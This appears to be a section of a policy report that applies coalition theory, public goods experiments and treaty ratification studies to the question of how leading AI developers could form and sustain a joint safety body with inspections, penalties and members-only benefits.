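A company has a reason to resign from a body if resigning lets it escape its share of a common cost. Economists have studied this problem mostly for governments that pollute the same sea or atmosphere. Their central idea is the self-enforcing agreement, which lasts without compulsion because no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses two models to examine what governments can achieve given that no third party can enforce an environmental treaty. The treaties do little good in either model.

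A court could hold a company, unlike a government, to the rules of a body it had joined. But no contract can make a company join, and its lawyers would probably insist on a right to leave. The theory applies to a company's decisions about whether to join and whether to leave.

### Five labs and a shared danger

The example below is this report's own illustration, with invented numbers. Five identical labs each choose a level of restraint, q, which could stand for extra testing before a release. Restraint by any lab makes a catastrophe less likely and so benefits all five, but each lab pays for its own. If Q is the sum of all restraint, each lab receives

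Q − q²/2

Because the cost depends on the square of q, each extra unit of restraint costs more than the last.

A lab that decides alone gains 1 from an extra unit of restraint and loses q by supplying it, so it stops at q = 1. If all five labs do this, total restraint Q is 5 and each lab receives 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. If the labs instead maximise their combined payoff, an extra unit is worth 5, because all five labs gain 1 from it, and each chooses q = 5. Q is then 25, and each lab receives 25 − 12.5 = 12.5.

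Now suppose only some of the labs form a coalition that maximises its members' total. With k members, each member chooses q = k, each outsider chooses 1, and Q is k² + 5 − k.

| Members | Restraint of each member | Each member receives | Each outsider receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 12.5 | – |

If one of five members leaves, its payoff rises from 12.5 to 16.5. If a second lab leaves, its payoff rises from 9 to 10.5. A member of the remaining three-lab coalition gets 6.5 whether it stays or leaves, so it has no reason to leave. Neither outsider has a reason to rejoin, since its payoff would fall from 10.5 to 9, so only three labs join.

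With the same type of payoff and ten countries, the agreement also has three members, according to a chapter on environmental treaties from FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency. That agreement achieves only 12 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 45 per cent in the five-lab example. Having few frontier developers is therefore an advantage, even though it doesn't make the coalition larger.

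Three is the maximum for payoffs of this particular shape, according to Harstad's (2024) survey of the field, *On International Cooperation*, but it is not a general limit. With other formulas, FAO's chapter reports stable agreements that range from no members to all countries, though when there are many countries, large agreements form only if full cooperation would add very little. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, likewise finds no fixed number, since some problems prevent even three countries from sustaining full cooperation while others allow 200 to do so.

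So the model can't predict how many AI developers would join a real body. More usefully, the last column of the table shows that the more the members do, the better it is to be an outsider. A developer may sincerely want a strict safety body to exist and still prefer to stay out of it.

### What a members-only benefit can buy

Members of that coalition reduce their restraint when one of them leaves. A joint body with written rules would more likely hold the remaining members to the same requirement. Suppose it requires a fixed q from all five labs and gives each member a benefit, s, that outsiders can't get.

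A lab that stays receives 5q − q²/2 + s. If it leaves and the others carry on, it goes back to a restraint of 1 and receives 4q + 1 − 1/2, or 4q + 1/2. It stays only if

5q − q²/2 + s ≥ 4q + 1/2

Moving everything except s to the right and doubling both sides gives

(q − 1)² ≤ 2s

The most restraint that the body can require is therefore 1 + √(2s).

Without a members-only benefit, the limit is 1, the level of restraint each lab would have chosen anyway, so the body could keep all five members but its rules would add no restraint. A benefit of 2 raises the limit to 3, and a benefit of 8 raises it to 5, the best joint level. Doubling the extra restraint therefore takes four times the benefit. Shared threat information, the Frontier Model Forum's main benefit, may be enough for modest rules, but stricter rules would need a benefit closer to the insurance that nuclear operators would struggle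 to get outside INPO.

A lab can also stay in the body and keep the benefit while secretly returning to a restraint of 1. Suppose inspectors catch it with probability d, and the body then withdraws the benefit. The lab complies only if (q − 1)² ≤ 2ds. With a benefit of 8, the body can require a restraint of up to 5 if detection is certain, but only 3 if the chance of detection is one in four. Without inspection, the limit is 1 however large the benefit is.

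In this example, the power to inspect (level 4) and the power to withdraw benefits (level 6) increase how much members will do. Companies would lose little by granting these powers if they already wanted the rules and only feared that others would cheat. But the formula leaves out any harm that inspection does to an honest member, and an AI developer would worry about its trade secrets. If admitting inspectors did each member harm equal to 1, that amount would have to be subtracted from the benefit of belonging.

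Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance. Trade restrictions might do this, but he warns that strong ones may lack credibility and legitimacy. An AI body's penalties might also lack credibility if imposing them hurt the members who did so. For example, a cloud provider that cut off a rule-breaking lab would lose one of its largest customers.

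### Ending the agreement when somebody leaves

A clause in the charter could end the agreement as soon as any lab left. All five labs would then return to a restraint of 1, and the lab that left would receive 4.5. Each lab receives 12.5 by staying at q = 5, so every lab stays, even without a members-only benefit.

The threat to end the agreement if a lab leaves is doubtful, because the other four would rather continue. Each would receive 4.5 if they ended the agreement, 8.5 if they continued at a restraint of 5, and 9 if they relaxed the rule to 4. They could amend the clause that requires them to stop, and a lab that expects this can leave and collect at least 16.5.

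Treaties use a similar device at the start when they take effect only after a minimum number of governments have ratified them. In the five-lab example, a minimum of four would produce exactly four members. Each would sign because without its signature there would be no agreement, and it would receive 4.5 instead of 9. The fifth would stay out and receive 16.5, so every lab would want to be the fifth. A minimum of five removes the incentive to stay out, provided each lab believes the others won't sign a new text without it. Labs are more likely to believe this if negotiating a new text would take a year in which nobody was bound.

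A lab might also stay because it fears that others would follow it out. Four members are not a stable group in this example, so one exit could lead to a second, leaving a stable group of three. The first lab to leave would then receive 10.5, less than the 12.5 it gave up. An agreement among all five can therefore last if each lab expects its exit to trigger another, but a lab that expects to be the only one to leave would still go.

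Harstad describes a more believable response to countries that stay out, which is to vary how long the agreement lasts. Governments negotiating a climate treaty have a reason to delay investing in clean energy, because a country that has already invested can cut emissions cheaply and the others will ask it to cut more. Frequent negotiations strengthen this reason to delay. A coalition with nearly every country in it prefers a long agreement, while one missing important countries prefers a short agreement in the hope that they will join next time. An important country that stays out therefore brings about a short agreement and less investment, which makes free riding less attractive. The coalition can carry out this threat without harming itself, because it prefers a short agreement when important countries are absent.

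An AI body could try to get developers to join by adopting its standards for three years if all the leading developers joined and for six months if one didn't. This would work best if developers were holding back on safety research for fear that whoever had the best safeguards would be asked to do more in the next negotiation. There is little sign of that so far, and the shorter term would be a weak threat to a developer that was glad to see its rivals renegotiate every six months.

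### High compliance with easy rules

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign, and some scholars concluded from this that enforcement matters little. They think violations come mainly from vague wording, weak administrations and economic or social changes that nobody controls. They recommend better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each member is doing. An AI body built on this view would hold few powers above level 3 and treat a missed safety test as a problem for members to solve together.

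In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accept the finding but dispute the conclusion. They imagine a school board member who compares orchestras in two districts. One district has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, yet its orchestras make no more mistakes than the other's, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. She has not considered that these orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose what they sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect someone to break.

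Their model has two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. If one cheats, the other retaliates for a set number of periods. Two periods of retaliation are enough to support a tariff cut of 5 per cent. Even permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the gains from the treaty. The cheater has to lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained by cheating, however much harm the cheating did to others. By that standard, the fines that some large brokerages treat as a normal expense are too small, even if they fully cover the customers' losses.

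Downs and colleagues find several famous treaties shallow when compared with what governments were already planning. SALT II, a nuclear arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals required by the Montreal Protocol came before governments had ratified it. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much more ambitious but had no effective enforcement, and its members broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers were close to 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and Japan systematically hid larger violations.

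Later arms treaties are harder to reconcile with the theory. The START agreement cut nuclear warheads by 40 per cent without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet political system, whose behaviour serves as the baseline, no longer exists. They may be right, but their measure of depth depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the treaty, and anyone can make a deep agreement look shallow by choosing a different estimate.

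The same uncertainty applies to AI companies' promises, such as outside red-teaming, which OpenAI was already doing and other companies may not have been. If the theory is right, we can't use the companies' fairly good record on publishing safety policies to predict how they would respond to an order to delay a launch.

### Starting small or starting broad

A body that wants strict rules might begin with the few members that also want them. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs et al., 1998) develops this argument. Suppose five labs want compulsory testing periods of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 weeks, and a majority vote sets one period for all members. If all five labs are members, the vote settles on 6 weeks, the middle preference. If only the three strictest labs start the body, the vote settles on 8 weeks. They can then admit the other two labs as they become willing to accept strict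 rules.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that this conflict between depth and participation comes from giving every member the same rule. Many agreements don't, including the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which set different emission limits for different countries. The founders of the postwar trade system invited 23 countries in 1947 and excluded no country for being too protectionist.

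The five-lab example can accommodate both positions. Suppose restraint costs one lab twice as much as it costs the others, q² instead of q²/2, and the members-only benefit stays at 2. That lab will accept a rule of at most about 1.91, while the other four will accept up to 3. If the body sets one rule that keeps all five, total restraint is 5 × 1.91, or about 9.6. If it sets the rule at 3 and lets the reluctant lab leave, the total rises to 12.5, because that lab still chooses 0.5 outside the body. If it requires 3 of the four and 1.91 of the fifth, the total is about 13.9. Excluding the reluctant lab therefore produces more restraint than weakening the rule for everyone, and giving that lab a separate rule produces the most.

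In Gilligan's numerical example, five countries produce a total of 2.2 units of pollution under a treaty that includes all of them, and 3.5 units under one that leaves out the heaviest polluter. The other four also pollute less when the heaviest polluter joins, because its cuts give them something in return for larger cuts of their own. However, the heaviest polluter would be better off outside. It joins only because Gilligan assumes that any invited country can block the treaty by refusing, so it can't free ride on the others' cuts. He acknowledges this limitation. His result supports different rules for different members but offers little guidance on how to get a free rider to join.

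Setting different rules for different members is also more awkward among competitors than among countries that share a lake. If Meta had to test for four weeks and Anthropic for eight, Anthropic would see the difference as an unfair advantage for Meta. A rule that depends on the model, such as Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier, would be easier to defend because companies would have different duties for a reason they can all check.

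A body could also start with many members and soft rules and make the rules firmer later. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) list the advantages of precise, binding rules that an outside party interprets, but stress that governments and firms often prefer softer ones. A developer that doesn't know what a new test will reveal about its models may accept an advisory standard and refuse a binding one. After a year of results, it may know enough to agree to firmer rules. Hassabis's plan to begin with voluntary review follows this reasoning.

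The voting argument suggests a problem with that approach. Companies that join while the rules are soft can also vote on whether to harden them, and those that joined because the rules were soft will vote no. The chemical industry's long delay in adopting outside checks may be an example. A charter could avoid the vote by setting in advance a date or test result that makes a standard binding. Some companies would then refuse to join, but the body would at least know from the start which ones they were.

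Economists disagree about whether to start with a broad, shallow agreement or a narrow, deep one. Harstad notes that shallow agreements can attract more participants. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* finds that a coalition whose members cooperate only partly can start small and grow large, but that governments have to choose between narrow, deep, long-lived agreements and broad, shallow, short-lived ones. In 2008, Barrett proposed splitting the climate problem into separate but linked agreements on individual gases. An AI body could likewise have one agreement on reporting incidents, which nearly everyone might join, and another on delaying releases, which might begin with three companies.

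### Voting when a member can walk away

In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli ask when a member will comply with a vote it has lost. They consider joint actions that work only if everyone takes part, which may be true of a pause in training. In one example with two members, an action gives a member that favours it a net gain of 0.5 and a member that opposes it a net loss of 0.2. Together they gain 0.3 even when they disagree, so both would do better over time under a rule that lets either of them commit the other. But the member that opposes an action still loses each time it complies.

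Assume also that each member is equally likely to favour or oppose any future proposal, independently of the other. Under that rule, each gains 0.2 per decision on average. If refusing to comply ends all future cooperation, a member that refuses saves 0.2 now and loses an average of 0.2 at every later decision. It complies only if it values a benefit at the next decision at least half as much as the same benefit today. A less patient member would defy the vote, so only unanimity would work.

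Patience here includes both how soon the next decision will come and the chance that a member will still be around for it. That chance may be low for frontier developers. A company that believes next year's model will settle the race has little reason to accept a damaging defeat now for the sake of votes in three years. The more Amodei's rivals share his belief in recursive self-improvement, the harder it will be to hold them to a majority decision. A body that decided many small questions every month would give its members more to lose by leaving.

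Maggi and Morelli also find that majority voting is easier to sustain when members usually want the same thing, because such members lose fewer votes and gain more from staying together. When members are moderately patient, the best arrangement is unanimity on high-stakes questions and majority voting on the rest. Under that arrangement, an AI body could adopt test methods by majority but would need everyone's agreement to block a release, which is the power its critics most want it to have.

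The model includes two partial remedies. Members can compensate whoever loses a vote, for instance by paying a developer for each week that they delay its launch, though payments can't keep a very impatient member from leaving. Members can also start with unanimity and move to majority voting later, which is the only direction in which organisations in the model change their rule. An enforceable contract would help more than either remedy, because a company that had to obey while it was a member could escape a decision only by resigning. If the notice period were longer than the delay in question, the company couldn't avoid the delay by resigning either.

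### Applying the theory to AI

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) considers the conflict between depth and participation for AI. A single central institution would have more political weight and spare governments from following several overlapping bodies, but it could be slow, and strict terms might keep important states out. With several bodies, governments and companies can choose the most lenient one. AI developers could already do something like this, since the Frontier Model Forum, CAISI, the White House accord and the planned Standards Authority all deal with safety testing in some form.

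In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager and colleagues proposed using trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying out. An international organisation would certify countries, rather than companies, for enforcing minimum safety standards. Certified countries would refuse imports that depended on AI from uncertified countries. They would also restrict exports of specialised chips and other AI inputs to those countries. Market access corresponds to the benefit s in the five-lab example, and it could be very large. A company could not leave by resigning, because its own government's law would bind it.

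Governments would then decide whether to join, and the American government's decision would matter most because all five leading developers are based in the United States. If the United States stayed out, the certified countries would have to ban the best models available to their own hospitals and armies. Barrett's doubt about credibility applies fully here. The proposal is more convincing as a way for the United States and its allies to bring in other countries than as a way to get the United States to join.

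Rivalry between the labs is the most important thing the basic example leaves out. An AI developer may win customers, or something much larger, by moving while its rivals wait, whereas a country wins no such prize by polluting more than its neighbours. Suppose that a lab gains 1 for each unit by which its restraint falls below the average of the other four, and loses 1 for each unit above it. A lab that decides alone then chooses no restraint at all. The best joint level is still 5, because no lab is ahead when all are equal, but the members-only benefit needed to keep them there rises from 8 to 12.5. With a benefit of 8, the most restraint that members will accept falls from 5 to 4.

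Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) models an AI race in which teams can move faster by taking fewer precautions. More teams and more hostility between them can raise the danger. So can knowledge of one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to cut corners. Even a level 1 body could therefore do harm if its members shared their progress as well as the risks they had found.

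The labs may also disagree about how dangerous their models are. A lab that considers the danger half as great expects half as much benefit from each unit of restraint. In the basic example, with a benefit of 2, it would accept a requirement of at most 2.5, while the others would accept 3. Test results that convinced it the danger was greater would raise its limit without giving the body any new power, but results showing that the models were safer than the labs had feared could lower every lab's limit. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) studied countries that differ in how much they suffer from pollution and found that such differences don't enlarge the stable coalition. When stable coalitions exist in their model, they are very small.

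All these results also assume that restraint adds up, so that four careful labs make the world much safer even if the fifth is reckless. That may be true when restraint slows progress and gives society time to prepare. It is less plausible for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because one careless release may be enough. Suppose instead that safety depends entirely on the least careful lab, and that each lab receives five times the lowest level of restraint, minus the cost of its own restraint. If all five choose 5, each receives 12.5 as before. A lab that drops to 3 receives only 10.5, so no lab wants to leave, and the body needs no penalty or members-only benefit to keep them.

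But a lab that stays at 5 while another drops to 1 ends up with −7.5, so each lab would want to know what the others were doing before it committed. Katzke and Futerman make a related argument about states in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which treats a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma. Each side would prefer to hold back if it were sure the other would too. In that situation, inspectors would be more useful to the members than fines, and a developer that refused to admit inspectors would give the others a reason to stop holding back.

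## Laboratory experiments on choosing an authority

In the five-lab example, three labs form a coalition and the other two benefit without joining. Economists have tested predictions of this kind in experiments where paid volunteers decide whether to give an authority some control over their earnings. An experimenter can change one rule, keep the others fixed and see who joins, which nobody can do with treaties or AI companies.

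### The public goods game

Most of the experiments build on the public goods game. Suppose four players each receive 20 points, which they can later exchange for money, and decide how many to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, whether or not they contributed. If nobody contributes, each player ends with 20 points. If everybody contributes everything, each ends with 32. But if one player keeps all 20 points while the others contribute all of theirs, that player ends with 44 and the others with 24.

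A point given to the fund returns only 0.4 points to the giver, so a selfish player contributes nothing. Real groups usually start fairly generous and contribute less as the rounds pass. Penalties for holding back can stop this decline if the players are willing to accept them.

### Moving to the group with penalties

In 2006 Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published an experiment in which 84 participants, in seven sets of 12, played 30 rounds. At the start of each round, players chose between two groups, each with its own fund. In one group, players could see what each member had contributed and could spend one point to take three points from another member or to give another member one point. The members did the punishing themselves, so this authority had no inspector or board.

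In the first round 37 per cent chose the group with penalties, and they earned about 39 points, compared with 44 for the others. By the last round 93 per cent were in it. They contributed 19 of their 20 points on average, while the few players outside contributed 3. The group with penalties is described as the "undisputed winner" in the original abstract, which Giberson (2006) quotes.

In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants in seven European cities between 2019 and 2021. By the last round, the share of participants in the group with penalties ranged from 64 per cent in Oxford to 97 per cent in Zurich. Results from five of the seven laboratories met all the criteria the team had set in advance. In Oxford and Warsaw, members of the group with penalties did not earn significantly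 more than players outside it.

The early reluctance mostly did not reappear. In each city, between 53 and 69 per cent of players chose the group with penalties in the first round. So although the original result is good evidence that people come to accept penalties, it does little to show that they start out opposed. The group with penalties earned less at first in every city, and in Valencia it took about ten rounds to overtake the other group.

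A player who left the group that used penalties also lost any share in its fund, so the fund worked like a large members-only benefit. An AI developer outside a joint body could still free ride on the members' restraint. The experiment therefore resembles a body that offers its members insurance or market access more than one that only lowers risk for everyone.

### Refusing to bind themselves while others stay free

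Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, let outsiders share the fund. Groups of four played 20 rounds, and each round had three steps:

- Each player said whether he or she was willing to join an organisation whose members had to contribute all 20 points.
- The willing players learned how many they were and voted on whether to go ahead, which required all of them to agree.
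- Members then contributed everything and split a running cost of 2 points, while outsiders contributed whatever they liked.

With the fund multiplied by 1.6, three members would each earn about 23.3 points even if the fourth player gave nothing. That is more than the 20 points they would each earn if nobody contributed, so in theory they should go ahead, but the fourth player would earn 44 points by staying out.

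The 44 participants in this version formed an organisation in 43 per cent of rounds, and 83 per cent of those organisations included all four players. When all four were willing, the organisation went ahead 69 per cent of the time, rising to 94 per cent in the last five rounds. When only three were willing, it went ahead 23 per cent of the time. In a second version, also with 44 participants, the fund was more productive. Players formed an organisation in about 60 per cent of rounds, but they still usually rejected one that left somebody out.

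Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the rejections to a dislike of unfairness, which is plausible, but the figures probably make that dislike look stronger than it was. One refusal was enough to stop the organisation, so if three players each independently approved 61 per cent of the time, all three would agree only 23 per cent of the time. Players also lost little by refusing. In rounds without an organisation, they still contributed 4.2 points on average and so earned about 22.5, less than a point below what a member of a three-player organisation would get. Because the same four people met for 20 rounds, a refusal could also put pressure on the fourth player to join next time.

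The chance to form an organisation still raised average contributions from 5.0 points to 10.6 in the first version. In the more productive version, contributions rose from 12.4 to 14.1, an increase too small to be statistically reliable. Groups in that version that failed to form an organisation contributed 8.5 points, less than groups that never had the option. The evidence for this difference is weak, but it suggests that a failed attempt to create an AI body could leave developers less cooperative than before.

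In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011), players first voted on how many members a coalition needed to take effect, and the number with the most votes won. Each player then decided separately whether to join. If too few joined, nobody had to contribute.

When the group did best with everyone contributing, coalitions formed most of the time and usually included everyone. In other sessions, contributions from half the group produced the entire benefit, and anything more was wasted. The ideal half-sized coalition formed in only 23 per cent of those trials, and a coalition of the whole group formed in 18 per cent. In the published version, *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, McEvoy reports that players often deliberately blocked profitable coalitions that would have let some players avoid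 contributing.

This could be a problem for Hassabis's plan to exempt models below the frontier, even if testing those models would not improve safety. The players in the experiment were identical, though, so only luck determined who was exempt. Developers could more easily accept an exemption based on what a model can do.

A charter could require all five leading developers to join before it took effect. The experiments suggest that people like such a requirement and often meet it when everyone's contribution matters. But the requirement would let Meta or xAI prevent the body from starting, as a single unwilling player usually did in the Amsterdam experiment by Kosfeld and colleagues.

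### Softer rules or a say in the rules

The organisers of a joint body might try to attract reluctant companies by asking less of them. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested this with 500 students, who played ten rounds for money in groups of ten. The payoffs had the same structure as in the five-lab example. A player acting alone did best by contributing 5 units, while the group did best if everyone contributed 50.

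| Rule | Average members, out of 10 | Average contribution per player |
|---|---|---|
| No coalition | – | 12.3 |
| Members contribute what is best for the coalition | 3.5 | 12.1 |
| Members contribute half of that | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| Members propose a minimum and the lowest proposal binds them all | 5.1 | 14.8 |
| All ten take part and the lowest proposal binds them all | 10, compulsory | 22.1 |

Halving the requirement drew no extra members, so contributions fell. Theory had predicted that the coalition would double from three members to six. Letting members propose the minimum drew significantly more of them, although they contributed 83 per cent of the strict amount on average. Players therefore seemed to care more about having a say than about a light burden. They also made their proposals after learning how many others had joined, which protected them from committing to a large contribution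 in a coalition that turned out to be tiny.

The pattern resembles what AI companies have signed, because the two texts that all five leading developers accepted leave each company some control over its own assessment. Offering Meta a part in writing the tests might do more to recruit it than making the tests easier. But players were still less likely to join after a round with a demanding minimum, and larger coalitions set less demanding minimums for their size.

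Under the lowest-proposal rule, the most reluctant member sets the minimum for everyone. The students all had the same reason to want a high minimum, but a developer that was behind its rivals might prefer a low one. Even among students, contributions were highest when nobody could stay out. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2014) conclude in *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* that voluntary coalitions are less effective than compulsory participation. For AI, compulsory participation would probably require a law.

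A say in the rules may also make people accept harsher penalties. *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* finds that punishing a whole group for some members' misconduct encourages cooperation when the members helped set up the penalty. An arrangement that makes developers share the cost of a catastrophe might therefore work better as a contract they negotiated than as a statute imposed on them.

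### Paying for an outside enforcer

Punishment by fellow members costs nothing until somebody uses it, while an outside enforcer needs staff and offices from the start. In *Self-Organization for Collective Action*, Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2011) asked players to choose between these arrangements. In Copenhagen, 260 participants played 28 rounds in groups of five. After four rounds without penalties, each group voted six times, and each vote set the rules for the next four rounds.

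Every vote offered two of three options: no penalties, informal penalties or formal penalties. Under informal penalties, a player could spend one point to take four from another player. Under formal penalties, players were automatically fined for each point they kept, and each paid a fixed charge per round for this system. In some groups the fine on offer was 0.8 points per point kept, which made it unprofitable to hold back. In others it was 0.4, which was too low to do that. The charge was either 2 or 8 points, equal to 10 or 40 per cent of what each player could gain from full cooperation.

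| Formal fine on offer | Groups that chose it over no penalties, first vote on this | Groups that chose it over informal penalties, last vote |
|---|---|---|
| Effective and cheap | Over 70% | 57% |
| Effective and expensive | Under 20% | About a third |
| Weak and cheap | Nearly 60% | Under 40% |
| Weak and expensive | Under 10% | Under 20% |

In the early votes, the charge mattered much more than whether the fine was effective. An effective fine with the high charge would have left each player with 32 points a round, against 20 if nobody contributed, yet most groups rejected it. They may have expected to cooperate reasonably well without it. The fine's effectiveness became more important in later votes, but the charge still mattered. Each row of the table covers only 12 to 14 groups, so small differences between percentages mean little. Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014) report that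 the main results held under several changes to the design.

About 80 per cent of groups rejected informal penalties in their first vote. When they voted again twelve rounds later, between 50 and 67 per cent accepted them. But most groups that were offered a cheap formal fine accepted it the first time. So groups initially objected more to being punished by other players than to penalties in general. They had some reason to, because players sometimes punished generous contributors. Players punished this way were more likely to vote for formal fines later.

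An impartial judge can reduce such abuse. Fehr reports that in an experiment on similar choices, punishment of cooperative players almost disappeared when judges decided the penalties. This supports giving an AI body's enforcement powers to independent staff rather than its competing members.

The cost of running an authority remains an obstacle. Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in *State or Nature?*, found that formal penalties designed by the players were popular and efficient when they carried no up-front cost. Dannenberg and colleagues also cite a 2008 experiment in which members of a coalition could break their promises and had to pay a third party to enforce them. Contrary to theory, this arrangement lowered average contributions. A company like Cohere might refuse to join an industry-funded body because of the fees, even if it accepted the body's powers.

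### From volunteers to companies

Participants in the Amsterdam experiment earned about €24 for two hours, and those in Copenhagen about $33. A student can give up a few cents to stop someone else from free-riding, but a company's directors have to justify the expense to shareholders, so fairness alone is probably a weaker motive for companies. However, AI developers compete for customers, whereas a player who earns more in the laboratory doesn't take anything from the others. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to refuse to join a body that doesn't bind a strong competitor.

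The volunteers who moved to the group with penalties could see both groups' average earnings before every choice. AI developers would learn more slowly. If one round corresponds to one major release and a developer makes four a year, the five to ten rounds that volunteers needed would take 15 to 30 months. The main benefit might also be invisible, because nobody observes a catastrophe that has been prevented. Members would see what they lost from each delay but would have to guess what they gained.

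Enforcement was also unrealistically good in several of the experiments. Kosfeld and colleagues' software made members contribute, and the formal fines in Copenhagen applied to every violation and never to an innocent player. Nobody had to show an inspector a trade secret. Real developers would consider whether the inspectors were competent and discreet, and whether a rule-breaker could hide from them, so they would probably demand more in return for joining than the volunteers did.

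The players also started every round with the same new endowment, so contributing less in round five did not give anyone a larger share of the fund in round six. A player who left the group that used penalties could rejoin it a round later on the same terms. But a developer that skipped a required test might use the time it saved to build a stronger model, and then use that model to build the next one. By the time the other developers could penalise it, it might no longer need anything they could withhold.

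## Statistical studies of treaties and international organisations

Governments have decided thousands of times whether to ratify a treaty, and a few hundred times to leave an international organisation. Datasets of these decisions let researchers compare strict arrangements with lenient ones. The comparisons suggest that precise duties discourage governments from joining, while inspections and penalties mostly don't. Researchers disagree more about whether authority later drives members out. One weakness of all this evidence is that governments help write the terms they accept.

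### Who ratifies environmental treaties

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, counted how many countries had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties by 2006. Ratification makes a treaty binding on a country that has signed it. Every treaty in the sample was open to all countries, so each could in principle attract the same members. The researchers recorded from the texts whether each treaty had features such as numerical targets or monitoring. They used a regression model to estimate the effect of each feature on the number of ratifications, allowing for the treaty's age and subject.

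| Feature of the treaty | Change in ratifications | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% | Yes |
| Help for all members | +79% | Yes |
| Help for developing countries | +648% | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | Yes |

Bernauer and colleagues estimate that a treaty that would otherwise attract 100 countries would attract about 70 if it set numerical targets. They had expected monitoring and enforcement to reduce membership as well, but found no sign of it. Governments therefore seem to worry more about what a treaty requires than about being monitored or punished.

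Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that the enforcement clauses may have been too weak to worry anyone. They recorded only whether a treaty had such a clause, so a committee that reads reports could count the same as a tribunal that imposes fines. The result is some evidence that companies would tolerate mild enforcement, but little evidence of how they would respond to a body that could stop a product launch (level 5).

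Treaties that sent disputes to an outside body, such as the International Court of Justice, attracted significantly more countries, but treaties with elaborate dispute procedures of their own did not. Governments may value an outside judge who can protect them from false accusations. An AI developer that feared an unfair verdict from its rivals might value one for the same reason.

The figure for help to developing countries is too large to take literally. If a treaty with 30 members added such help, the model would predict 224 members, which is more than the number of countries in the world. Negotiators probably offer help mainly when they need nearly every country to join, so part of the apparent effect comes from that aim. Similar help could still attract smaller AI companies. Google doesn't need help to pay for safety tests, but a company like Cohere might join more readily if the body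 paid for some of them.

Ratification counts also give every country equal weight. The model predicted that 64 countries would ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and 109 had done so by the end of the study. But the United States never ratified it, and its emissions mattered more than those of dozens of members combined.

Other research points in the same direction. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a conference paper on the world trade system, notes that the few studies comparing agreements at one point in time find little evidence that deeper agreements have fewer members. It describes this as consistent with Gilligan's argument that the tradeoff between depth and membership disappears when members can have different duties.

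### The selection problem

Negotiators can predict which terms governments will reject, and they often remove those terms before anyone signs. Suppose they are working on twenty treaties. Ten concern easy problems and would each attract 150 countries, with or without penalties. The other ten concern hard problems and would each attract 100 countries without penalties, but only 50 with them. The negotiators therefore put penalties only in the easy treaties.

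A researcher who compares the finished texts will find an average of 150 members in treaties with penalties and 100 in treaties without them. Penalties will seem to attract members, even though they would have halved the membership of the ten hard treaties. This is a selection problem, because the treaties that would have revealed the effect don't exist. The AI regulator that Zuckerberg and Huang reportedly helped to stop is missing from the record for the same reason.

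Bernauer and colleagues give two reasons to think their results hold despite this problem. If negotiators could adapt every text to suit everyone, all treaties would have similar numbers of members, but membership in the sample ranges from 1 to 180. The main results also held when the researchers looked separately at rich and poor countries, large and small ones, and democracies and autocracies. These checks show that negotiators don't adapt texts perfectly, but negotiators may still adapt them somewhat. Bernauer and colleagues accept that they probably underestimate how much specific obligations deter countries from joining, and perhaps how much monitoring and enforcement do too.

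Selection can also exaggerate how much penalties deter countries from joining. Governments have more reason to include penalties when members will be tempted to cheat, and the same temptation may keep some countries out. A treaty with penalties may therefore have few members because the problem it addresses is difficult. Bernauer and colleagues expect selection to understate the deterrent effect more than it exaggerates it, but they can't confirm this with their data.

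### Clauses that limit the risk of joining

Governments can reduce the risk of joining without weakening the main rules. Koremenos (2016), in *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her book on treaty design, describes a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Most of them give members some way to limit or end their commitment:

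- The typical agreement lasts for a fixed period. More than 80 per cent of economic agreements have an end date, compared with just over half of environmental ones.
- About 70 per cent of the agreements say how a member can withdraw.
- About 19 per cent have an escape clause, which lets a member suspend a duty in certain circumstances without leaving.
- Governments had attached reservations, or exemptions from particular provisions, to 32 per cent of human rights agreements by the time they took effect, but to only 1 per cent of economic ones.

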